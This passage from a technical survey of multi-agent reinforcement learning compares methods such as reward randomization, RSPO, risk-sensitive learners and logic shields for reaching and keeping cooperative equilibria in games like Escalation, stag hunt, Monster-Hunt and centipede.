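The three features are a joint catch, eating an apple and meeting the monster while alone, with original weights of [5, 2, −2]. Ordinary policy gradient failed to find the best strategy. Changing the weights to [5, 0, 0] removes the reward for apples and the penalty for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained on these weights learned to walk to the same square and wait there. This works because the monster comes to them and can't reach one without reaching the other.

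Waiting is cooperative, but a better strategy is to meet first and then walk towards the monster together, which takes less time per catch. The weights [5, 0, 2], which reward an agent even for meeting the monster alone, usually led to waiting and occasionally to the better strategy. No set of weights was consistently the best, but after fine-tuning, RPG always ended with the agents walking towards the monster together.

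Tang and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds, and RPG earned clearly more than all six alternatives. One alternative trained as many pairs as RPG, but all on the original reward, so RPG's advantage came from changing the reward and not just from training more pairs.

Yasir and colleagues' finding that agents did better after first training without a reward for foraging is independent support.

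### Using the other strategies

The pairs that don't win the scoring step can still be useful as training partners. In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues took policies trained with eight sets of reward weights. Some went straight for the monster, some tried to hunt it with the partner, some went for it while keeping away from the partner, and some only ate apples. They trained a new agent with half of these policies as partners and tested it with the other half.

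The new agent had to work out from its partner's behaviour what kind of partner it had. It averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples with partners that tried to hunt together, and 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples with partners that only ate apples. Agents trained on varied partners can therefore learn to limit their cooperation to partners that are likely to cooperate too.

Much of the later work with random reward weights has this purpose. It often uses Overcooked, a game in which agents prepare and deliver meals together, and tests whether an agent can work with partners it has never met:

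- *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains 24 partners on different combinations of event rewards.
- *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) trains 12, giving tasks such as chopping ingredients or washing plates either a bonus or a penalty.
- *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) draws a random weight for every event and makes the weights smaller for events that happen more often. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, for example, so the weight for picking up a plate is about three times as large.

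A similar adjustment might help in Escalation. The joint-step feature is never more than 1, while the penalty feature can reach 49. If both weights come from the same range, the penalty will usually have far more influence late in a streak.

Performance also depends on how evenly the draws cover the possible weights. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) trained agents on ten sets of weights for six Overcooked events, let the policies vote on each action, and paired this group with partners trained on unknown weights. On one kitchen layout, a group trained on a single set of weights scored 67.4, and a group trained on purely random weights scored 85.6. The score rose to 131.4 when Powell and colleagues divided the range of each weight into ten equal bands and used every band once. Even spacing also beat random draws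 on the two other layouts, though by less.

Random draws can fall close together by chance, so the agents may learn nearly the same thing in some of the ten runs. By the same reasoning, evenly spaced weights could reduce the number of runs that reward randomization needs, although the experiment measures how well agents work with strangers, not how often they find the best equilibrium.

### Knowing which rewards to change

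Reward randomization requires knowing which events make up the reward. These are easy to list in Escalation, but the more events there are, the less likely a random draw of weights is to be useful. If cooperation needs the highest of ten weights, all drawn from the same range, only one draw in ten will give it that.

A designer can also reward the wrong events. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied an Overcooked kitchen in which one agent has to pass ingredients over a counter to the other. The game's usual training bonuses include 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one that nobody has ordered. In 150 test episodes, agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups, all worthless. Most contained a single onion instead of the required three.

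Urgun and Gungor replaced random draws with a language model that inspects the rewards for harmful incentives and rewrites the terms responsible. As in reward randomization, they train new agents on each altered reward and select the version whose agents perform best on the original task. The selected version brought an average return of 87.2, compared with 65.6 for a hand-designed reward. With only five runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

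The effect of who receives the bonuses is much clearer. The hand-designed version split its bonuses equally between the two agents. When the same bonuses went only to the agent that performed the rewarded action, the return fell from 65.6 to 0.4. The agent that supplied the ingredients no longer received a share of the bonus for putting them in the pot, so it had little reason to supply them. Good weights aren't enough if the reward goes to the wrong agent. Escalation avoids this problem because every joint step rewards both agents.

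### Changing the reward while agents learn

Reward randomization also requires the designer to be able to change the rewards during training, usually for both agents. This is possible in a simulator, but not when the agents belong to other people and are already learning from their own rewards. An outsider may still be able to add to those rewards. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) studies a mediator who does this, with the stag hunt as an example. The mediator doesn't know exactly how the agents learn, and tries to bring them close to a chosen outcome while keeping the added rewards small.

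The background table's game shows why such payments can be temporary. When both agents hunt stag with probability θ, the gradient is 12θ − 11. A bonus of s for hunting stag raises it to 12θ − 11 + s. Two agents that start at 0.5 therefore need a bonus of more than 5 to begin moving towards stag. At 0.75, a bonus of just over 2 is enough. Above 11/12, the agents are in stag's basin of attraction, so the mediator can stop paying and their own rewards will keep moving them towards stag.

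To calculate this bonus, the mediator has to know the payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) drop this requirement in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Their mediator knows the rules and its own goal but not what the players want. It offers payments, observes how the players respond, and uses this to estimate how much more each player values one option than another. It then recommends actions and makes payments that steer the players towards the equilibrium it prefers. Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt and a small version of poker.

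They prove that, with high probability, the average payment per round shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8) after T rounds. This is slow, since halving the bound on the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the players are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done. Neural networks trained by policy gradient don't generally have this guarantee.

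### Choosing the best equilibrium

Even with full control over training, someone has to decide which equilibrium is best. In Escalation both agents prefer longer streaks, so either agent's score can be used to rank the equilibria. In other games the two agents may prefer different equilibria, and there is no neutral way to rank them. Tang and colleagues suggest scoring equilibria in such games by a weighted average of the two agents' rewards, βU₁ + (1 − β)U₂. The designer still has to choose β, and that choice can decide which agent gets its preferred outcome.

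## Changing exploration or attitude to risk instead of the reward

Reward randomization works only if someone can list the events that a game rewards and change the size of those rewards. Other methods keep the game's own reward as the final goal but change what agents try during training or how they value uncertain outcomes.

### Rewarding only new behaviour

Zhou and colleagues' Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO) trains policies one after another, starting with ordinary PPO. Each later policy earns the game's reward only in episodes that the earlier policies would have been unlikely to produce.

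To apply this rule, RSPO looks at the trajectory τ of an episode, which is its sequence of states and actions. For each earlier policy πⱼ it computes

NLL(τ; πⱼ) = −Σ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. An action that πⱼ would take 96% of the time adds 0.04 to the sum, and one that it would take 1% of the time adds 4.6. The trajectory passes if the sum reaches a threshold δ for every earlier policy. Let φⱼ(τ) be 1 if the trajectory passes the test against πⱼ and 0 if it fails, and let φ(τ) be the product of all the φⱼ(τ). The filtering objective is then

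J_filter = E[φ(τ) Σ γᵗrₜ],

where rₜ is the game's reward at step t and γ is the discount rate.

Early in training most trajectories can fail the test, and the agents would learn nothing from them. RSPO therefore adds a novelty bonus for the failures:

J_switch = E[φ(τ) Σ γᵗrₜ + λ Σⱼ (1 − φⱼ(τ)) NLL(τ; πⱼ)].

The agent gets no game reward for a trajectory that fails, only a bonus, scaled by λ, for differing from the policies that trajectory resembles. Once every trajectory passes, only the game's reward remains. Zhou and colleagues argue that the simpler method of adding the bonus to every trajectory changes the goal itself, so the final policy might not be optimal in the original game unless the bonus were carefully reduced during training.

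RSPO has two features that should help in Escalation. While a trajectory fails the test, RSPO ignores the game's penalties as well as its rewards, so agents aren't penalised for being left alone. The agents can also share one policy, so a push towards new behaviour changes both of them at once, which is necessary for leaving a poor equilibrium.

RSPO reached full cooperation in its second iteration, without any information about which events the game rewards. The filtering rule may explain why it didn't stop at a short streak first. Zhou and colleagues set δ for these games at 0.6 times the average NLL of a random agent's trajectories. If the first policy takes its favourite action 96% of the time and each of the other four 1% of the time, a random 50-step episode has an average NLL of about 185, so δ is about 111. Even agents that took only the 1% actions would need 25 steps to reach this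 threshold.

In this version of the game, a broken streak ends the episode. An early desertion would therefore usually leave the episode too short to pass, so its penalty would never count, and neither would the points from a short streak. (This is a calculation from the rule as written, and no experiment has tested it.)

The agents finished training with the game's penalty in force, unlike the pair that Tang and colleagues trained with the weights [1, 0], so the result is slightly better evidence that full cooperation is stable. But the filter still gives no game reward for behaviour that resembles the first policy, so it also blocks one way the agents could return to not cooperating. The experiment shows that the agents reached cooperation, but not whether they would keep cooperating without the filter.

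### How many equilibria RSPO found

Over ten iterations, RSPO found an average of 7.7 distinct equilibria in Escalation. The evolutionary algorithm that sorts policies by their number of joint steps found ten, but it had a large advantage because that number identifies the equilibrium in this game. It also stored many policies before they had finished learning, so some of the ten may not have been equilibria.

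RSPO has difficulty separating neighbouring equilibria. A policy that stops after ten steps and one that stops after eleven make the same choices until the tenth step, so their trajectories look alike. Training also becomes unstable when there are many earlier policies, because the bonus changes abruptly whenever a φⱼ switches between 0 and 1. For the ten-iteration runs, Zhou and colleagues used smoothed switching, which replaces each φⱼ in the bonus with the share of recent trajectories that passed that test. Without smoothing, RSPO did about as well as reward randomization.

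The paper also proves that the filtering and switching objectives lead to new optimal policies, but the proof assumes that several distinct policies all earn the highest possible reward. Escalation's equilibria give different rewards, so the evidence for RSPO in this game comes only from the experiments, which used three random seeds.

### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of RSPO separately in Monster-Hunt, where agents can eat apples alone or catch the monster together. Over 20 iterations, the full method found four types of strategy: eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner, waiting at an edge, and chasing it together, which gives the highest reward. No version with parts removed learned to chase the monster together. Without any bonus, the share of trajectories that passed the filter stayed low throughout training.

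A bonus for unfamiliar actions wasn't enough either. The agents can wait in many places, and each place counts as new behaviour even though the rewards are much the same. RSPO therefore adds a second bonus based on reward. For each earlier policy, it trains a network to predict the game's reward, then gives the agents the squared error of that prediction as the bonus.

Zhou and colleagues used both bonuses in Escalation. The reward-based bonus squares the error, so an unexpected loss earns as much as an unexpected gain of the same size. If the network predicts 0, then before scaling, a first joint step earns a bonus of 1 and being left alone at L = 5 earns about 20. In trajectories that fail the filter, agents can therefore gain from being left alone, which teaches ordinary learners to leave.

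The timing of a diversity bonus also matters. SMERL, another method for finding varied policies, adds its bonus only after an agent scores well. An agent that needs new behaviour to reach a high score therefore can't earn the bonus that would encourage it. In the stag hunt games, SMERL kept producing the same non-cooperative strategy.

### A low average with a high upper tail

An ordinary learner compares actions by their average return, which can hide how good the best outcomes are. Suppose two agents have reached L = 4 in Escalation with k = 1.5, and one estimates a 0.4 probability that its partner will follow. If the partner follows, the agent expects 8 more points from the streak. Otherwise, it loses 6. Following is worth 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.4 on average and leaving is worth 0, so an ordinary learner leaves.

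But early in training, the partner is unreliable partly because it is still exploring. If both agents learned to follow, the 8 points would be the normal result. The upper tail of the distribution can therefore be a better guide than the average to what cooperation would bring.

Liu and colleagues built a learner around this idea, called GRSP, and Liu and Fang developed it into ARSP. Both learn the whole distribution of returns for each action, in the form of quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the return stays below 90% of the time. They then reweight the distribution with Wang's transform, a formula from insurance pricing:

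g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η),

where u is a cumulative probability, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and η sets the attitude to risk. A negative η gives more weight to the best outcomes. With only two outcomes, the transform simply raises the probability of the better one. At η = −0.5, a 40% chance counts as about 60%, and following in the example is worth about 2.4 instead of −0.4.

The agent chooses the action with the highest total of average return plus a bonus. The main part of the bonus is the reweighted value multiplied by c√(log t / t), where c is a constant and t counts time steps. The bonus affects only the choice of action, not the rewards the agent learns from. As t grows, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the average return.

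With c = 1, the bonus would make the agent in the example keep following until about step 180. The average alone favours following once the partner follows more than 43% of the time. If the partner follows that often by step 180, the agent continues without the bonus; otherwise it goes back to leaving. The bonus gives the agents time to enter the basin of attraction of cooperation, much as a mediator's temporary payments do.

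*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a reason to reduce the bonus over time. In a one-step game, risk-seeking agents reached the maximum reward more often than agents using standard exploration. But in long episodes, agents that always seek high returns never exploit what they have learned. In Escalation, a permanently risk-seeking agent might keep following a partner that often leaves.

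### What the risk-seeking agents achieved

Liu and Fang first tested ARSP in a ten-round stag hunt with a belief threshold of 11/12, the same as in the background table. In each round, both agents get 2 if they hunt stag together, an agent that hunts stag alone loses 10, and an agent that hunts hare always gets 1. The ARSP agents learned to hunt stag together every time.

The closest competitor among the baselines was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change its partner's next learning step. LOLA agents didn't cooperate reliably. They achieved little in Monster-Hunt, and Liu and Fang suspect that the method doesn't scale to larger games.

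In Escalation with k = 1.5, ARSP outperformed LOLA and the five other baselines. The five include MADDPG, whose value estimates use information about all agents' policies, and LIAM, which learns to infer a partner's behaviour from the agent's own observations. Better information about the partner was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. This fits the view that the main difficulty is how the agents respond to risk.

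The streaks may still have been short. In a separate test with a cooperative partner trained by the same method, an ARSP agent averaged 11.3 points per 30-step episode, while an unbroken streak would earn about 26. The light reappears in this version, so agents that ended each streak together after only two or three steps would earn about 10 to 13 points per episode if regrouping took four steps. ARSP agents reached some cooperation that the other methods didn't, but this average doesn't show that they followed the light when a large loss was at stake.

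The ablations suggest that agents in Escalation need help with two obstacles, the rarity of joint steps and the risk of following. Removing the risk-seeking bonus made learning slower, more variable and less successful. ARSP also has an exploration bonus for actions whose returns vary widely above the median. Removing this exploration bonus lowered returns in Escalation but made no difference in Monster-Hunt, where meetings are more common because the monster walks towards the agents.

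How the preference for risk enters learning also matters. When Liu and Fang replaced Wang's transform with a measure that counts only the best part of the distribution, returns were lower and more variable. Another risk-seeking method, R-IQN, builds the preference into how it samples from the distribution instead of adding a separate bonus. Agents trained with it failed to cooperate in the ten-round stag hunt and made only one or two joint catches per episode in Monster-Hunt.

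Both versions of the method also fix η in advance, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. This could matter in Escalation, where the possible loss changes at every step. With η = −0.5 and L = 10, an agent that looked one step ahead and chose only by the reweighted values would still need to be about 85% sure that its partner would cooperate.

### How attitude to risk changes the threshold

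Attitude to risk can also enter through the entropic risk measure, which values an uncertain payoff X at

(1/β) log E[e^(βX)].

An agent is risk-seeking when β is positive and risk-averse when β is negative. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that the risk-seeking version amounts to a form of optimism, in which an agent values its situation as if everyone's behaviour could shift towards better outcomes, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The paper covers only games in which all agents receive the same reward, whereas in Escalation an optimistic agent can lose points that its partner doesn't.

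Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, derive the belief threshold under this measure. In the notation of the background section it is

p* = (e^(βd) − e^(βc)) / ((e^(βa) − e^(βb)) + (e^(βd) − e^(βc))).

For the background table, the threshold falls from 0.92 at β = 0 to 0.67 at β = 0.25 and 0.36 at β = 0.5. At β = −0.25 it rises to 0.99.

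The same formula applies to a single step of Escalation. Mohammadi and colleagues don't discuss that game, so these thresholds are calculations for k = 0.9 and an agent that looks one step ahead:

| Streak length L | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 25 | above 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

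For a risk-seeking agent, the threshold stops rising after the first few steps and never exceeds e^(−β), because once the possible loss is large, making it larger hardly changes the value of following. With β above about 0.69, the threshold stays below one half at every streak length, as it does for a fully prosocial agent. The prosocial agent follows because it also cares about its partner's loss, while the risk-seeking agent follows because it largely ignores the size of its own.

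Mohammadi and colleagues then study a population whose members revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. In a stag hunt like the one in the background table, the population settles in the long run on joint stag if it is sufficiently risk-seeking and on joint hare if it is sufficiently risk-averse. This extends the result of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in which the population settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium. The extended result covers keeping cooperation as well as reaching it, but only if the attitude to risk is permanent. It doesn't apply to ARSP's agents because their bonus fades.

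### What risk aversion buys

In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) deliberately make agents more cautious because learning in many games never converges. One of their examples is an inspection game, where one player decides whether to comply with a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't converge.

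In their method, each agent imagines an adversary that changes the partner's policy to hurt it. The adversary pays a cost for departing from the partner's real policy, and this cost is lower the more risk-averse the agent is. The agent's own choices also stay partly random. If τ measures each agent's risk aversion and ε the strength of the pressure to be random, then for suitable cost functions the game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind whenever

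16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

This condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, so designers can meet it in any game by choosing how cautious and how random the agents are. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that, under further technical conditions, their learning algorithm converges to this equilibrium in Markov games.

A unique equilibrium would remove the problem of several equilibria in Escalation, but probably in favour of the cautious one. We can calculate it for τ = 2 and ε = 0.2, which satisfy the condition. In the background table's stag hunt, each agent hunts stag only about 2% of the time. In a single step of Escalation with k = 0.9, each agent follows about 21% of the time at L = 1 and about 2% at L = 10. (These figures use one of the pairs of cost functions that the theorem covers, and Zhang and Mazumdar didn't test either game.)

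Their risk-averse agents did cooperate in a gridworld experiment, but there cooperating was the cautious choice. Each agent walks to either a cooperation zone or its own defection zone, and once both have arrived, an agent's reward per step is:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

The worst result of cooperating is 0.5 and the worst result of defecting is 0, so an agent that tries to avoid the worst result cooperates. In Escalation, the worst result of following is a loss of kL, while leaving always gives 0, so the same attitude that led agents to cooperate in the gridworld would lead them to leave.

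In these experiments, risk aversion mostly made results more consistent. Across ten gridworld runs, risk-averse agents converged faster and with less variation than risk-neutral ones. In a pursuit game where two agents chase a third, the risk-averse agents averaged 36.7 points with a standard deviation of 2.7 across five runs. A multi-agent form of PPO averaged 35.5 with a standard deviation of 4.9, and MADDPG averaged 30.2 with a standard deviation of 9.5. Consistency is less valuable in Escalation, where ordinary learners already quite consistently fail to cooperate.

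### Constraining the agents' actions

Designers can also restrict what agents do. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) adds a "shield" to each agent, a small logic program that estimates how likely each action is to comply with a set of rules. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that estimate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An action that is certain to break the rules gets a probability of zero.

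In a two-by-two stag hunt, PPO agents without shields hunted hare and earned about 2 points per round. With a shield that forbade hunting hare, they earned 5 in every round. This was guaranteed, since hunting stag was the only action left to each agent.

Another shield steered agents towards the game's mixed equilibrium, where each hunts stag 60% of the time, the same figure as the belief threshold. Unshielded agents never settled there. The shielded agents hunted stag 58% of the time and earned about 2.6 points per round.

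In the Markov Stag Hunt, a grid game based on Peysakhovich and Lerer's, Chatterji and Acar steered agents only towards cooperation. Their weak shield applied when both agents were near a stag, while the strong one encouraged hunting wherever they were. These are the averages per episode for two agents:

| | Stags caught together | Penalties for hunting alone | Plants harvested | Reward in training |
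|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.1 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Weak shield | 12.8 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 68.5 |
| Strong shield | 77.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 386.9 |

This is a more informative test than the two-by-two game, because the agents still had to learn how to reach the stag together. But the rules are meant to stay in force after training, so we can't tell from the results whether agents would keep cooperating without them. Unlike with RSPO and the risk-seeking learners, the designer also has to know in advance which behaviour counts as cooperative.

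Shielding only some of the agents can still help. In groups of five, the number of stags caught rose with the number of shielded agents. The effect was strongest when all five agents shared the same networks, because what the shielded agents learned then also changed how the unshielded agents behaved.

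## Whether cooperation lasts once it is reached

An agent can stop cooperating because of fear or temptation. In the case of fear, it would cooperate if it were certain that its partner would too, but it isn't certain enough. In the case of temptation, it earns more by leaving even if its partner is certain to cooperate. Both terms describe payoffs. In the notation of the stag hunt table, there is fear if d is larger than c, and temptation if b is larger than a. Escalation involves only fear, because an agent that leaves a reliable partner gets 0 instead of 1.

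Two agents that have learned to cooperate to the end of the game have no reason to change as long as both stay reliable. Their cooperation could end because of noise in the partner's behaviour, a return to the original reward after training on an altered one, a new partner, or a rule that rewards leaving. In Escalation, researchers have directly tested only the change of partner, and that test was weak. Most of the evidence comes from other games.

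### Noise

If the partner follows with probability q at every step, the earlier comparison of gain and loss for one more step sets a limit on the streak. Following pays only while

L < q / ((1 − q)k).

This limit is calculated from the rules, and none of the Escalation papers gives it. The table shows it for k = 0.9. The last column gives the average number of further joint steps before a streak breaks by accident, if both agents follow with probability q and the episode has no time limit.

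| q | Following pays while L is below | Average joint steps before an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 9.3 |
| 0.99 | 110 | 49 |

Agents explore during training by sometimes acting at random. If an agent with five actions picks one at random 10% of the time, it steps off the path 8% of the time, and its partner should stop at L = 13. Exploration therefore breaks many streaks by accident, and it also teaches agents to end streaks early, before an accident would lose them too much reward. Agents can keep stopping at 13 after exploration ends, because doing so is an equilibrium even without random actions.

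Noise doesn't make cooperation unravel completely, though. Below the limit, even an agent that looks only one step ahead gets a higher reward by following than by stopping, so knowing that its partner will stop at 13 doesn't give it a reason to stop at 12.

The habit may also take a long time to form. At q = 0.95, only about 13% of streaks last from the first joint step to L = 21, so the agents rarely reach the part of the game where following is no longer worthwhile. If exploration fades quickly, they may never learn to stop following there.

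The published experiments weren't designed to measure this. Tang and colleagues gave their PPO agents a small bonus for unpredictable choices, which discourages perfectly reliable behaviour. Liu and colleagues turned exploration off whenever they measured performance, so their results leave out accidental breaks. They describe the cooperative policies in Monster-Hunt as very stable and say that neither agent had an incentive to deviate, but they didn't test how much noise would change that. A direct test in Escalation would start with a pair of agents that follows to the end, continue training at several fixed levels of exploration, and check whether the streaks shrink towards the limit.

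### When the original reward returns

The fine-tuning step of reward randomization returns agents to the original reward, which tests whether their cooperation lasts. Agents in Monster-Hunt kept cooperating through this step, but Tang and colleagues skipped it in Escalation. Their most detailed results come from a simplified version of Agar.io, where agents are tempted to exploit a cooperating partner as well as afraid of being exploited.

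In this version, two learning agents share a dish with five smaller cells controlled by a script. A cell can eat another if it is at least 1.2 times as large, and an agent's reward is its change in mass. Scripted cells are fast and run away. When Tang and colleagues played the game themselves, they never caught one with a single undivided cell. Two agents can surround a scripted cell, but they must stay close together, which gives the larger agent a chance to eat the smaller one. An agent that loses all its mass is out for the rest of the episode.

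Tang and colleagues varied two weights. The first multiplies the reward for eating the other learning agent. The second sets how much the agents share their rewards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (each receives the average). In the original game, the weights are [1, 0]. In the standard setting, an agent that loses mass loses the same amount of reward, and in the aggressive setting it loses none.

These are averages per episode over three training runs. A joint hunt means catching a scripted cell while the other learning agent is nearby, and an attack means eating part or all of the other learning agent.

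| Training | Reward | Joint hunts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard:** original reward only | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Best of several runs on the original reward | 3.82 | 1.94 | 0.30 |
| Weights [1, 1] | 3.84 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| Weights [1, 1], then original reward | 4.34 | 2.03 | 0.55 |
| **Aggressive:** original reward only | 3.55 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Weights [1, 1] | 4.62 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Weights [0, 1] | 5.07 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
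| Weights [0, 0] | 5.97 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| Weights [0, 0], then original reward | 8.91 | 2.04 | 0.90 |

Tang and colleagues report that in the standard setting, agents trained only on the original reward cooperated occasionally and then stopped. The agents first learned to hunt and sometimes hunted together. Then one happened to eat the other, which brought a large immediate reward and made the policy more aggressive. In the end the agents kept apart and hunted alone.

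When the agents share the reward, neither has anything to gain from eating part of the other, because one gains what the other loses and their average doesn't change. Agents trained this way hunted together 2.20 times per episode. Tang and colleagues then restored the original reward and trained only the critics for 3 million steps, then the whole agents for another 17 million. Joint hunts fell slightly to 2.03 per episode, a change well within the variation between runs. The reward rose, partly because the agents also hunted alone more often.

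Cooperation lasted for at least 17 million steps after temptation returned. This is weaker evidence than it seems because both agents used the same network. An update that made one agent more likely to attack also made its partner more likely to attack, so neither could learn to exploit a partner that kept cooperating. Two agents with separate networks might behave differently.

Under the original reward, the agents in the best of several ordinary runs cooperated almost as often as the fine-tuned pair, so part of the benefit of sharing was that it made cooperation reliable from run to run.

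### Mutual sacrifice

In the aggressive setting, agents can create reward by feeding each other, because the one that eats gains x and the one that gives up the mass loses nothing. When agents shared this reward fully, the smaller one waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it, and they almost never hunted together. Sharing removed the conflict between the agents but did not lead to the cooperation that Tang and colleagues were looking for.

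Agents trained with the weights [0.5, 1] occasionally took turns feeding each other. One agent split into smaller cells and let its partner eat some of them. Once the first agent had regained enough mass, the partner did the same. Agents trained with [0, 0], which removes the reward for eating the partner, combined this exchange with joint hunting.

When the original reward returned, these agents hunted together more often than before, and their reward rose by about half. Attacks also became more frequent, but many were probably voluntary sacrifices by the partner, which were counted together with betrayals. Each agent could now earn a large reward by eating its partner completely. The agents didn't do so, probably because it would end both the joint hunting and the exchange for the rest of the episode.

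### A new partner

An agent with a new partner should keep cooperating if the partner cooperates and stop if it doesn't. The adaptive agents that Tang and colleagues trained with varied partners had to tell from behaviour alone which kind of partner they had. During training, only the agents' critics received the partner's identity, which made learning more stable.

The Monster-Hunt results described earlier, with partners that tried to hunt together or ate only apples, varied little. With partners that always walked straight to the monster, the adaptive agent averaged 16.3 joint catches with a standard deviation of 19.2, which suggests that it cooperated fully in some training runs and hardly at all in others.

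In the ten-round stag hunt, Tang and colleagues tested an adaptive agent against partners with fixed rules:

| Partner | Rounds in which the adaptive agent hunted stag |
|---|---|
| Always hunts stag | 9.3 |
| Copies the agent's previous move, starting with stag | 7.3 |
| Chooses at random | 5.4 |
| Always hunts hare | 3.6 |

The order is sensible, and Tang and colleagues count this as successful adaptation. The last figure still means a large loss. Hunting stag alone in this game loses 50 points, so 3.6 such rounds leave the agent about 174 points down, when it could have earned 10 by always hunting hare. Results again varied widely between runs.

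The hardest test was a change of partner in the middle of an Agar.io episode. The adaptive agent played 175 steps with one type of partner and 175 with the other. Tang and colleagues compared its reward in the second half with that of two specialists brought in at half-time:

| Second-half partner | Adaptive agent | Cooperative specialist | Competitive specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
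| Cooperative | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The adaptive agent did nearly as well as the better specialist when its partner turned competitive. When the partner turned cooperative, it recovered only about half of the difference between the two specialists. It did start cooperating again after a bad first half, so its distrust wasn't permanent. (The paper lists the original weights, [1, 0], as the ones that produced the cooperative partners, although agents trained on them rarely cooperated in the earlier experiment. The labels may be wrong.)

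Liu and Fang's risk-seeking agents adapt without any reward at test time. During training, part of each agent's network learns both to choose actions and to predict the partner's actions. At test time, the agent keeps improving its predictions, which also changes the features on which its own choices depend. Liu and Fang compared agents trained with and without this prediction task. The cooperative partners came from their own method, and the defecting ones from MADDPG. The figures are average points per episode:

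| Game | Cooperative partner, without prediction | With prediction | Defecting partner, without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-round stag hunt | 20 | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |
| Monster-Hunt | 20.6 | 21.4 | −15.0 | −12.1 |
| Escalation (k = 1.5) | 9.5 | 11.3 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

In the stag hunt, the agent without prediction hunted stag alone in all ten rounds. The agent with prediction usually lost 10 points in the first round and then switched to hare. Adaptation was much less effective in Monster-Hunt, where an agent could have kept its score above zero by avoiding the monster and eating apples.

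The Escalation result is hard to interpret because the agent had so little to lose. A partner that doesn't cooperate from the start never builds a long streak, and following alone at L = 0 carries no penalty. If a cooperative partner stopped cooperating at L = 10, the agent would lose 15 points in a single step, before it had seen any sign of the change, and adapting could help it only in the next streak.

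### A reward for leaving first

The centipede game also lets two players build up a larger payoff in steps, but it rewards the player who leaves first. It goes back to Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). The players take turns to either pass, which makes a shared pot grow, or stop, which ends the game and gives the larger part of the pot to the player who stopped.

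In a version with six moves, the pot starts at 2 and grows by 2 after every pass except the last. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If nobody stops, the players split the final pot of 12 equally.

Backward induction solves the game starting from the last move. At the sixth move, player 2 gets 7 by stopping and 6 by passing, so player 2 stops. At the fifth move, player 1 gets 6 by stopping but 5 by passing, since player 2 would stop next. Player 1 therefore stops. The same argument applies at every earlier move, so player 1 stops at the first move and gets 2, while player 2 gets nothing. Both would have got 6 if they had kept passing.

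*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) gives the general condition for this result. A player must always get more by stopping than by passing and having the other player stop next, and the player with the last move must get more by stopping than by passing. Stopping at the first move is then the only Nash equilibrium outcome. Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) proved that players stop at the first move if it is common knowledge at the start that they will choose rationally at every point they actually reach.

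Rosenthal argued for a different approach, in which players assign probabilities to each other's later choices and then decide as if they were playing alone. The belief threshold is based on the same reasoning. At any of the first four moves in the example, a player who passes loses 1 point if the other stops next. If the other passes, the player can stop on its next turn and gain 2. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the other will pass is above 1/3. In Escalation at k = 0.9, an agent that looks one step ahead needs a probability above 0.90 at L = 10. Cooperating takes much less trust in the centipede game, but cooperating to the end is an equilibrium only in Escalation.

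### What learners do in centipede games

Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, studied learners that value each move by its average payoff over all the rounds in which they made it. They usually choose the highest-valued move but sometimes explore. Jehiel and Samet proved that if a game of this kind has a single backward-induction solution and exploration is rare enough, the learners eventually play close to that solution. *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games* proves that learners also converge to that solution if they choose each move with probability proportional to the total payoff it has brought.

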